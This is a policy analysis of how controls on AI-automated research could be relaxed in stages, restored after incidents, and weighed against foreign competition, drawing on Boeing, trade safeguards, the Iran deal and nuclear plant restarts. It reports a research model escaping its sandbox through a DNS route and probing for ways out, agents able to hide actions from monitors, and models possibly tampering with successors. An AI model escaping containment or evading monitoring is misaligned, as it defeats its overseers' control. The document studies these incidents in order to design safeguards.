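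Officials could also restore the computing cap quickly, because a company can move chips from research back to paying customers within days. Permission to build new data centres would be much harder to reverse.

### From 90 days to 14

Suppose safeguards meet the release threshold and the regulator cuts the wait from 90 days to 60, then to 30, then to 14, the length Anthropic is now trying on itself. Each step lasts two generations of models, and a company finishes training a new model every 120 days. Reviews would naturally take place on the day a new model finishes training, because its wait starts then.

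| Wait | Models on trial | Review | Time the newer model has worked in research by the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | First and second | Day 240 | 60 days |
| 30 days | Third and fourth | Day 480 | 90 days |
| 14 days | Fifth and sixth | Day 720 | 106 days |

The schedule would take about two years. At each review, officials would look at how many planted sabotage attempts the monitors caught, how quickly staff resolved the monitors' alerts, and whether any serious incident had occurred. At the last review, they would decide whether to drop the final 14 days.

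Counting steps in model generations would loosen the control too quickly if progress sped up. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, the whole schedule would take only a year, and the second model would enter research on the same day officials judged the 60-day step. The control would loosen fastest when the danger was probably growing fastest. If steps were counted in months instead, a company might finish no new model in eight months, leaving officials with nothing to judge. The law could require each step to last two generations and at least eight months. A minor update shouldn't count as a generation, so each new model would have to be measurably better at research than the one before.

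A company can get through probation without a serious incident even if the looser rule is unsafe. Suppose the rule causes such incidents at random, once every four generations on average. A company would still have about a 61% chance of getting through two generations without one, and about a 22% chance of getting through all six. If four companies went through a step together, the chance that none of them had a serious incident in two generations would be about 14%. The regulator should therefore pool their results, and an incident at one company should stop the others from moving to the next step until officials know the cause.

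### Boeing's production and solar tariffs

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight, because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. Later that month the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 planes a month until the agency was satisfied with the company's quality control. The FAA and Boeing tracked six measures, such as hours spent redoing work and shortages of parts.

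Boeing's production stayed below 38 a month for well over a year, partly because of a strike, so the cap was not much of a test until production reached it around mid-2025. In October 2025, after inspectors reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the cap to 42. Boeing said later increases would come in steps of five, at least six months apart, and it planned to reach 47 during 2026.

A shorter waiting period can also go untested. If a company takes 80 days to fit a new model into its research anyway, nobody learns much from cutting its wait from 90 days to 60. Only models that entered research as soon as the rule allowed should count towards probation.

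The FAA also gave back some of Boeing's power to inspect its own planes. From late September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took alternate weeks to issue the certificates that new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft need before delivery. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's standards with its own. An AI regulator could likewise have outside evaluators clear one model and the company's own staff the next, and check whether the staff found fewer problems.

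The FAA didn't commit itself to a timetable, but world trade rules fix much of theirs in advance. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Safeguards, a country may restrict imports when a surge of them seriously injures a domestic industry, for up to four years, or eight with an extension (ten for a developing country). If the restriction lasts more than a year, the government has to loosen it at regular intervals. If it lasts more than three, the government also has to review it by the halfway point and consider ending it or loosening it faster. To extend the restriction, the government needs evidence that the industry is adjusting, and can't make it stricter than it was at the end of the first term.

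The United States used these rules to protect its solar panel makers with a tariff that started at 30% in February 2018 and fell by five points a year to 15%. In 2022 the government extended the tariff for four more years, starting at 14.75% and falling by a quarter of a point a year to 14%. These smaller cuts met the requirement to loosen at regular intervals, because the agreement sets no minimum step, but importers would hardly have noticed them. A regulator reluctant to relax the 90-day law could likewise cut the wait to 89 days and then 88, so the law should fix the size of the steps.

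The eight-year limit doesn't guarantee an end to protection either. In October 2025, with less than a year left on the European Union's steel safeguard, the European Commission proposed a replacement that would double the tariff on imports above a quota from 25% to 50%.

Under WTO rules, after a safeguard ends, the government normally can't restrict the same product again for as long as the first restriction lasted, and for at least two years. Drafters of an AI law should leave this rule out, because it would have the same drawback as Ackerman's limit on declaring a new emergency.

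### When small steps limit overhang

Relaxing a control in stages speeds up research by the same total as lifting it all at once, but it gives safeguards time to catch up between steps and lets officials stop after any of them. In Gan's model, if AI advances a tenth of the way through the takeoff in 90 days, ending a 90-day wait all at once speeds up research by 26%. Cutting the wait to 60 days speeds it up by 8%, cutting it to 30 days adds another 8%, and the cuts to 14 days and then to zero add about 4% each.

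If AI advances three tenths of the way in 90 days, each of the first two cuts speeds up research by 26%, as much as abolishing the whole wait in the slower case. If progress changed from the slow case to the fast one partway through the schedule, the cut from 30 days to 14 would speed up research by 13%, more than the first cut did, although it removes about half as many days. Officials should recalculate each step's effect before taking it, and make the step smaller if progress has sped up.

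The first cut, from a 90-day wait to a 60-day wait, causes the largest proportional increase in the time each model has to work on its successor. With a new model every 120 days, a 90-day wait leaves each model only 30 days to do that work before the successor finishes training, and a 60-day wait leaves 60. If the main worry is that a model might tamper with its successor, this cut needs the closest monitoring.

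With a cap on computing power, relaxing in steps can leave the overhang larger than before. Suppose a company's total computing power doubles every year, and officials raise a fixed cap on its research computing by 25% every eight months. Total computing power grows by about 59% between increases. After three increases, the ratio of total computing power to the cap would be about twice what it was when relaxation began, so suddenly ending the control would cause a bigger jump. To reduce the overhang, each increase has to exceed the growth in computing power since the last one. Setting the cap as a share of the company's computing power avoids this problem, but then research speeds up as that power grows, without any decision by officials.

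As with the law's expiry date, a company could gain by declaring late that a model is finished. Under the schedule above, a model that finished training on day 230 would wait until day 290, but one that finished on day 240 could start on day 270. Officials can prevent this by applying the shorter wait to models that are already waiting.

### Two restarts at OpenAI

So far, practical experience of restarting AI research comes from companies that paused their own work. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using tools with possible internet access on its research computers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed the workloads one by one and restarted those that could run safely under new controls.

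For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. It had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might cross the critical threshold for cyberattack in OpenAI's safety policy. During the pause, the company strengthened the barriers between risky work and the internet and extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

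When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards. Much of the work on Astra was also on hold, and safety research was to move to the more secure environments first. A regulator could stage a restart the same way, by the size and purpose of the work. Anthropic did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make a pause necessary.

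The new barriers failed within five weeks. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that on 20 September, OpenAI gave a research model some clues and asked it to identify the author of a blog post. The model was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found that it could still reach the service that turns website names into network addresses, and it used this to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the route by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, including four about how to search the web, fetch websites or find another way out.

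OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do further red-teaming (attacking their own defences to find weaknesses) before restarting. The company's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

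OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. By then it had barred internet access and used teams of AI agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings.

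This is a better exit test than most of those in the gain-of-function and Wells Fargo cases, because it required someone to attack the safeguards. Still, finding and fixing several flaws suggests that others may remain. A regulator could ask for another round of attacks after the repairs and allow a restart only if that round found nothing serious.

OpenAI chose the conditions and decided for itself that it had met them. Zinner asked whether the laboratory that lost control should make that decision alone. Three days before the restart, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it described full safety cases as an aspiration. It published its detailed account of the new defences on 23 October, about three weeks after training resumed.

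Two outside organizations, METR and the safety group Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it uses in production, but the groups had not verified the fixes. Under the 90-day law, officials could refuse to count a fix until somebody outside the company had tested it.

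OpenAI has proposed shared rules that would require companies to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

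### What brings the old rule back

A clause that automatically restores controls after an incident needs to define which incidents trigger it. Damage would be a poor test, because the September escape apparently did little harm but revealed that a barrier was not working. Counting every unauthorised action would trigger the clause constantly, given that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations since July about unauthorised activity by its agents. A workable list might cover a model escaping its permitted environment, evading its monitors or tampering with another model's training or testing.

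It also matters who has to act after an incident. OpenAI's August monitoring rules put the burden on the people who want to continue. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause work at once if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. By November the company had automated part of this, and work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

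The best-known snap-back clause in international law uses the same principle. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions. Restoring them would normally have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Instead, any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and the Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't pass one, for example because a member vetoed it, the sanctions returned.

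France, Germany and the United Kingdom reported a breach by Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, the resolution to keep UN sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, so the automatic return did not ensure that every state would enforce them.

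The same design could work for the 90-day law. After a listed incident, the company would return to its previous step within, say, seven days unless the regulator published a finding that the report was a false alarm. An understaffed or reluctant regulator could then no longer protect a company by doing nothing.

Lengthening the wait wouldn't restrain the model that caused the incident, however. Suppose a model finishes training on day 480, enters research on day 494 under the 14-day rule, and escapes on day 540. Restoring the previous step's 30-day wait wouldn't remove it from research, because it finished training 60 days earlier. The AI Futures Project, writing about slowdowns in general, says that if a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the most urgent thing is to take that model out of use until better safeguards are in place. A snap-back clause should both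 lengthen the wait and suspend the model that caused the incident.

Going back a step also causes a long delay. After the escape on day 540, the models that finish on days 600 and 720 would each wait 30 days. The 14-day step would begin again on day 840 and end on day 1,080, a year later than planned. This delay gives the company a good reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to conceal them.

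### Why a return can fail

People may be afraid to use a return clause. The one in the Iran nuclear deal restored all the old UN sanctions at once, and Iran had declared that it would treat this as a reason to stop keeping its own promises. Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019. The three European governments in the deal opened a formal dispute in January 2020 but waited more than five years to restore sanctions. They acted only when their power to do so was about to expire, on 18 October 2025. The United States had tried to use the clause in 2020, after leaving the deal, but most of the UN Security Council rejected its right to do so.

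Controls are easier to restore if they were relaxed in small steps. An AI regulator would find it much easier to move one company from 14 days back to 30 than to put the whole industry back on 90. The law should also name who can report an incident, including embedded evaluators, because a regulator that has just approved a relaxation may be reluctant to admit that it was a mistake.

Incidents can also stay hidden during probation without a cover-up. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Monitoring relies partly on the reasoning that models write down as they work, but Fortune noted research showing that this reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect a model's motives or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide their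 intentions in that reasoning. A fall in alerts during probation could therefore mean that the models were behaving better or had become harder to read. Planted sabotage helps to tell the two apart, because officials know how many attempts the monitors should have caught.

Deliberate concealment needs a different remedy. American pilots who report an unintentional mistake within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA usually escape a penalty. An AI law can't waive the longer wait entirely, because the wait protects the public as well as punishing the company, but it could treat companies that report incidents more leniently. A company that reported an incident within a few days would go back one step, while a company that hid one would go back to the 90-day wait and start the schedule again.

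The hardest problem is that returning to stricter controls can't undo what happened under looser ones. The nuclear deal had limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and years of experience with better centrifuges. Restoring the sanctions did not remove the uranium or the experience.

An AI company returned to a longer waiting period would keep any better algorithms that its newest model had found, and any successor that the model had helped to train. The law could require the company to record which models worked on which, and any model that the offending one had helped to build could not be used for research until outside evaluators had tested it for tampering. Officials can do little about the algorithms, because staff who have learned a better training method will remember it. Regulators should therefore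 be readier to delay a step than they would be if they could fully reverse it.

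## How nuclear plants restart after safety shutdowns

A reactor is still the same machine after two years idle, so its regulator can find out what went wrong and check whether the owner has fixed it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written procedure for this, Inspection Manual Chapter 0350, which covers reactors shut down because of a serious event or persistently poor performance. The procedure is far more specific about how a shutdown ends than any of the AI proposals.

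### A panel, a checklist and a decision

The head of the plant's NRC region decides whether to use the procedure, with the agreement of the agency's director of reactor regulation. According to NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), an important consideration is how much the owner still has to find out about its problems. If the owner already understands them and has a sound plan, the plant may stay under ordinary oversight.

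The regional head then appoints an oversight panel, typically of about nine officials. A senior regional manager usually chairs it, a headquarters official is the deputy, and the inspector stationed at the plant is a member. The panel can't make decisions without at least one member from headquarters, presumably so that a regional office can't decide alone about a company it deals with every week.

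The panel writes a restart checklist that records how risky each problem is, why it is on the list, who is responsible for it at the NRC and at the company, and which inspection report settled it. The panel can add problems that inspectors discover later, even if they had nothing to do with the shutdown, but only if they meet set criteria, such as a risk grade above green, the lowest of the NRC's four colours. Without such criteria, officials could keep a plant shut by adding items indefinitely.

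The owner also has to commission an outside assessment of its safety culture, which the panel reviews and can supplement with its own. The panel should hold public meetings about every three months. The last meeting takes place near the plant, after the other checks and before the restart decision.

The panel then makes a written recommendation, with reasons, on whether the plant is safe to restart. The regional head decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the NRC's commissioners ordered the shutdown themselves, they may have to approve the restart too.

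After a restart is approved, the panel normally stays for another three to six months, and longer if it sees a need. Several routine performance indicators are meaningless until a plant has run for a while, so extra inspections replace them until then. The panel leaves only when the owner meets criteria written for that plant, which should include operating safely and having a working system for finding and correcting its own faults.

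The manual sets no deadline for the NRC's decision. It warns that a plant under this procedure takes up far more NRC staff than usual, which could weaken inspections elsewhere. It also tells inspectors at the owner's other plants to watch for spending cuts there. An AI regulator with a few dozen experts would have the same staffing problem if it had to supervise one company's restart while the others kept operating.

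### What Davis-Besse had to fix

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cooled its reactor with water containing boric acid. NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) recounts how this water leaked through small cracks in one of the nozzles that let control rods into the reactor vessel. The acid ate into the vessel's steel lid. The plant shut down to refuel on 16 February 2002, and in early March workers found what Nuclear Engineering International describes as a football-sized hole in the lid. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held in the coolant there. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, called it the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

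The panel issued its checklist in August 2002 and revised it three times. The final version had 31 items:

| Subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 2 | Why the head corroded, and why nobody noticed |
| Equipment | 6 | The replacement head |
| Safety programmes | 9 | Controlling corrosion from boric acid |
| Organisation and people | 2 | Whether changes in management had worked |
| Readiness to run | 4 | Operators' performance |
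| Licensing | 7 | Legal approvals, mostly for the new head |
| Earlier commitments | 1 | Promises the owner made in March 2002 |

The owner, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), took a new head from an unfinished plant in Michigan. Workers cut an opening in the containment building to bring it in, then closed the opening and tested the building for leaks. They also brought the cooling system to normal pressure and temperature to check the head. Inspections during the shutdown turned up unrelated faults. One was a risk that debris would damage the emergency cooling pumps, so FENOC modified the pumps.

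Management problems took longer to address. FENOC concluded in its own analysis that managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required. In February 2003 the NRC found the analysis too narrow because it largely left out engineering and the corporate head office. The NRC accepted a broader version in July.

On 23 November 2003 FENOC declared the plant ready and asked to restart. Equipment then failed, operators made mistakes, and NRC inspectors found further problems, so the NRC postponed the meeting it had planned for 18 December. It approved the restart on 8 March 2004. The NRC treated the premature request as evidence that the company still couldn't judge its own condition, and as part of the approval it required outside organisations to assess the plant's operations, engineering, safety culture and handling of faults every year for five years. FENOC chose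 the assessors but had to name them to the NRC 90 days in advance and send it the results.

Nuclear Engineering International later reported that the company had met the terms of the order. The panel also stayed in place longer than the usual six months. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* (2004) lists a public meeting in December, nine months after the restart.

The most useful detail for AI is that FENOC mistakenly claimed to be ready. By then the new head had passed its tests, and a checklist that covered only equipment would have been nearly complete.

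### The decision to let it run

The NRC nearly found the hole earlier. In 2001, after cracks appeared in similar nozzles at another plant, it asked owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FENOC wanted to wait until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but in late November the director of reactor regulation accepted a compromise that let the plant run until 16 February with some extra precautions.

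The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticised this decision in December 2002. The NRC's chairman replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), which quotes the five findings in full and rejects most of them.

The inspector general found that the delay was driven largely by a wish to spare the company money. Staff also seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when they should have asked whether they had reasonable assurance that it was safe. They had picked 31 December for practical reasons, so they struggled to explain why it was any safer than 1 January. The director said he had never intended to issue the draft order because he thought it lacked a legal basis, but the inspector general found nobody else on the staff who shared that doubt. Staff had also agreed to the delay without fully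 understanding the extra precautions or writing down their reasons.

The commissioners accepted only part of the last finding and none of the others. The NRC published its reasons in December 2002, a year after the decision. The commissioners replied to the other findings that expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern in the extra weeks, that the original request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the cracks were within the range staff had predicted. They called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise staff over corrosion they hadn't known about.

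This defends the crack predictions well but the decision less well, because the staff had analysed the known danger, a nozzle breaking off, while a worse one was developing a few centimetres away. GAO concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion but didn't, because its oversight failed to produce accurate information about the plant. A second inspector general's inquiry looked at leaks and corrosion during refuelling in April 2000, almost two years before the discovery. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed on behalf of the NRC's staff that the agency's programmes needed improvement.

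How fast the hole grew is still in dispute. The NRC had accepted FENOC's technical explanation only as plausible, because direct physical evidence was missing. In 2007 the NRC learned that FENOC had since commissioned another analysis, which concluded that the hole could have formed within a few weeks. If so, much of it might have formed during the seven-week extension. But FENOC wanted that analysis for a dispute with its insurer, so it had an interest in showing that the damage was sudden.

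A safety case for AI could fail in the same way, by being right about every danger it covers but leaving one out. The question about 1 January would also apply to the 90-day law, since nobody can show that day 90 is much safer than day 89. Its drafter could answer in advance by stating in the law that the date stands unless a company proves an earlier one is safe, and that officials must publish their reasons before any exception takes effect.

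### Why one reactor waited two years and another 22

| Reactor | Stopped | Restarted | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | 2002 | 2004 | Repairs and changes in management |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 1979 | 1985 | Hearings about the owner |
| Browns Ferry Unit 2 | 1985 | 1991 | Corrective work |
| Browns Ferry Unit 3 | 1985 | 1995 | Corrective work, after Unit 2 |
| Browns Ferry Unit 1 | 1985 | 2007 | The owner didn't decide to restart it until 2002 |

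The reactor with a hole in its vessel had the shortest shutdown.

Three Mile Island Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, was shut down for refuelling when Unit 2 partly melted in March 1979, and it was not damaged. In June, Unit 1's owner proposed a schedule that would have restarted it around 1 September, according to an NRC filing, but the commissioners ordered it to stay shut. Their August order required a hearing, a decision and a review before any restart.

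NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) describes the hearings that followed, which took more than 155 days and had 13 parties. After the record closed in 1981, two senior operators came under investigation for cheating in licensing exams. A former operator alleged that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak measurements before the accident. The company that had run the plant pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and didn't contest six others. Each discovery restarted the argument about whether the owner was fit to run a reactor.

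Investigators couldn't always establish who had done what, so the commissioners relied mainly on staff changes. The owner barred the old Unit 2 operators from running Unit 1, except one whom investigators had cleared. It replaced senior executives, added three outside directors with their own safety staff, and rebuilt the training programme.

The commissioners voted 4 to 1 to lift the order in May 1985, The Christian Science Monitor reported, even though two questions about management were still open. One was whether the owner's president had sent a congressman a truthful message about the accident. The commissioners held that the law required them to lift an emergency shutdown once the concerns behind it were gone, even if some proceedings were unfinished. Opponents, including the state of Pennsylvania, challenged the decision in court, and a stay kept the reactor shut through the summer.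 The stay ended in October, when the Supreme Court declined to extend it (*Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1985).

The exit condition therefore accounted for most of the six-year shutdown. The commissioners required a full hearing on a broad question, so any new scandal could prolong it. At Davis-Besse, the NRC approved the restart while a federal investigation of possible wrongdoing was still under way, and assigned a manager to watch the investigation for safety problems. This approach is faster, but it depends on officials' ability to separate past misconduct from present danger, which is hard when the same people are still in charge.

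The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, shut all three reactors at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1985 over problems with management and performance, and agreed not to restart any without the NRC's consent (NRC 2007). It brought back Units 2 and 3 and left Unit 1 idle. TVA (2007) explains that its board chose to revive Unit 1 in 2002, when demand for power was growing, and called this the best business decision. The work cost about $1.8 billion, involved replacing 200 miles of cable and took five years. The other 17 years passed before TVA decided to revive the reactor, so the length of the 22-year shutdown mostly reflects the economics of electricity, not slow regulation.

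TVA also planned to connect the reactor to the grid briefly and then trigger automatic shutdowns to see whether the safety systems worked. An AI regulator could run a similar test at little expense by ordering an unannounced halt to a company's automated research before each cut in the waiting period and timing how long the company takes to comply.

### Japan: one regulator and two more vetoes

Japan had 54 reactors when a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. The others shut down without a general order. Japanese reactors stop for inspection about every 13 months, and each one stayed off after it stopped. Apart from two that ran for about a year from mid-2012, no reactor restarted until August 2015.

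The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 parliament replaced it with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued new standards in July 2013 covering earthquakes, tsunamis, loss of power and terrorist attacks. The standards apply to both old and new reactors, and each owner has to show that its plant meets them.

The reviews can take years, and a plant can fail them. The regulator rejected Tsuruga Unit 2 in November 2024, about nine years after its owner applied, because the company couldn't rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. The company had also rewritten geological records during the review. Restarted plants can also lose their permission to operate. Owners get five years to finish certain counter-terrorism facilities, and Sendai Unit 1, the first to restart under the new standards, had to stop in March 2020 because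 its owner had missed that deadline. It restarted that November after the work was finished.

A reactor that passes the regulator's review can legally restart, but in practice that isn't enough. Owners have safety agreements with the host towns and prefectures, and by custom they wait for the governor's consent, which has no checklist or deadline. Courts can also stop a reactor that the regulator has approved. In March 2016, weeks after Takahama Unit 3 restarted, a district court halted it at the request of residents of the neighbouring prefecture, who had no say in the consent. A higher court reversed this a year later. The regulator's technical review doesn't cover evacuation plans, but in 2021 another court barred Tokai No. 2 from running because the plans for evacuating more than 900,000 people nearby were inadequate.

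Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, had to satisfy both the national regulator and the governor before restarting. Its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), also ran Fukushima Daiichi. Units 6 and 7 passed the main technical review in December 2017, after the regulator had also examined whether TEPCO was fit to run a reactor. From 2021 to December 2023, the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant because of security failures, including an employee entering the control room with a colleague's pass. The governor consented to the restart in November 2025, and Unit 6 started on 21 January 2026. TEPCO stopped it almost at once after an alarm during the withdrawal of control rods, and restarted it on 9 February. Unit 7 missed its October 2025 deadline for counter-terrorism work, which TEPCO expects to finish in 2029.

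Unit 6 was the 15th reactor to restart under the 2013 standards. Fifteen years after the accident, fewer than half of the 33 reactors that Japanese companies have not decided to scrap had restarted.

The delays have had one clear benefit, since the security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa came to light after the plant had passed its technical review. But each body with a veto can add its own delay, and nobody has to consider the total. A company under the 90-day law could likewise satisfy the federal regulator and then have to wait for California and a court. The law could at least specify which bodies are involved, what each one decides and by when.

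### What an AI regulator could take from this

A written list of restart conditions would improve most of the AI proposals if officials publish it early and set criteria for adding to it. Davis-Besse's list appeared five months after the discovery. An AI model that caused a problem could be out of use by then, so the list should describe what a company's safeguards must achieve with its newest model rather than repairs to a particular model.

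The decision also needs a named person responsible for it. Khanna's planned ban would leave approval to "an agency." Under the NRC's procedure, one official decides, two others agree, and the panel's reasons are on file, so everybody knows whom to ask if the restart goes badly.

The company has to show that it can find its own faults, as well as prove things about its models. At Davis-Besse, NRC inspectors kept finding problems the company had missed, and the NRC gave this as a reason for the five years of outside assessment in its approval letter. An AI regulator could compare the number of weaknesses a company reports with the number outside testers find first, and refuse to shorten the wait until most come from the company. Companies might then report trivial faults to improve the ratio, so the count should include only serious ones.

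Other parts of the nuclear experience don't transfer to AI. Engineers know how steel cracks and how heat moves through water, so the NRC's staff could predict the cracks correctly. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do. FENOC could also test its new head at full pressure before restarting the nuclear reaction, but the only full test of whether a model can do AI research safely is to let it do some.

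Reactors hardly change over time. TVA applied lessons from restarting Units 2 and 3 to Unit 1 more than a decade later, because the three were nearly identical. An approval for automated AI research would go out of date within months, so a company that trains a measurably more capable model should have to repeat the tests to keep its approval.

An idle reactor also costs its owner money, but it doesn't put the owner permanently behind. Other power stations supply the electricity, and the owner can sell as much as before once the reactor restarts. An AI company that stopped for two years, as Davis-Besse did, would come back several generations behind any competitor that had kept going. A regulator could prevent this at home by holding every company to the same rule, but it has no such power over companies abroad.

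## Escape clauses for when rival states keep developing

An escape clause lets a state loosen or leave a control because of what other states are doing. A control on American research shrinks the American lead while rivals abroad keep developing AI, and at some point most legislators would rather lift the control than fall behind. A good escape clause specifies in advance how close a rival must come to catching up, and who decides whether a rival has come that close.

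### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the United States stops all work on better models and China doesn't. If $C$ is the time China needs to catch up, $R$ the time American companies need to get back to full speed, and $M$ a safety margin, the halt can last for

$$T = C - R - M$$

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year. To restart, companies would have to reassign chips and staff and then train a new model. If that takes four months and the government wants two months to spare, the halt can last about six months, much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

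The margin covers only small mistakes. If officials expected China to take 12 months to catch up but it took only 8, they would order the restart in month 6 and companies would reach full speed in month 10, two months after China caught up.

The 90-day law would use up the lead more slowly than a halt, and officials could undo it faster. Companies would keep training models during the wait and could use them in research as soon as it ended, so $R$ might be a few weeks. Gould and Bostock's forecast implies that a 90-day wait would delay superintelligence by about six months in total, roughly half of a one-year lead.

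The size of the lead depends heavily on the measure. Most published comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of them are Chinese. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On general benchmarks, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can finish and found a lag of about 4.4 months.

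| Comparison | Lead in months | Left after six months for restart and margin |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, December | 3.1 | −2.9 |
| Task length, September | 4.4 | −1.6 |
| Cybersecurity, October | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project, capabilities now | 4 to 8 | −2 to 2 |
| AI Futures Project, catch-up after an American halt | about 12 | about 6 |

A negative number means that the government should have ordered the restart before the halt began. So, depending on the measure used, the United States can halt for half a year or not at all.

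The last row is higher because it measures something different from the other figures, which show how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Chinese companies made much of their progress by copying American work, and if the Americans stopped there would be nothing new to copy. The comparisons also leave out unreleased models, so they probably understate the American lead.

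A lead can also shrink with no control in force. By Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months even if American companies never slowed down. A clause triggered by any shrinking of the lead could therefore end a control that did not cause the change.

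### Copying and theft

Chinese developers can train their own models on the answers of stronger American ones, which is called distillation. They can also reuse American algorithms or, with the help of spies, steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The AI Futures Project thinks American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal.

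In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can erase most of it overnight by these means. The leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state, so $C$ in the formula could be close to zero for any model that already exists. A slowdown would then seem to sacrifice less, because the United States couldn't rely on that lead anyway and could use the extra months to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while improving security quickly might leave the United States further ahead once models become superhuman.

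The right response depends on how the rival caught up. If China caught up through its own research, faster American research would restore the lead. If it caught up by stealing model weights, faster American research would mostly give it better models to steal, and the urgent task would be to stop the theft. An escape clause based only on the size of the gap would loosen the control in both cases.

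Parrack mainly argues that the real American advantage is computing power, where the US leads China by about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Under Gan's square-root rule, that might make its research 1.9 times as fast once the two have equally good models. If that rule is right, an American company whose rival had caught up could match the rival's speed with under a third of its own computing power. A government could then accept a smaller margin $M$, because being level for a month or two would not be a disaster.

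This depends on the nine-to-one figure and on how each country divides its chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio nearer seven to one. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips in a single project. If the biggest American company had a quarter of the American total, it would have 1.8 times the computing power of a pooled Chinese project on Epoch AI's figures, and its research would be only about a third faster.

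### Leaving a treaty because of "extraordinary events"

Cold War arms treaties let each state judge for itself when to leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 all allowed, in nearly the same words, a state to withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject had jeopardized its supreme interests. The state had to say what the events were and give notice, three months under the NPT and six under the other two.

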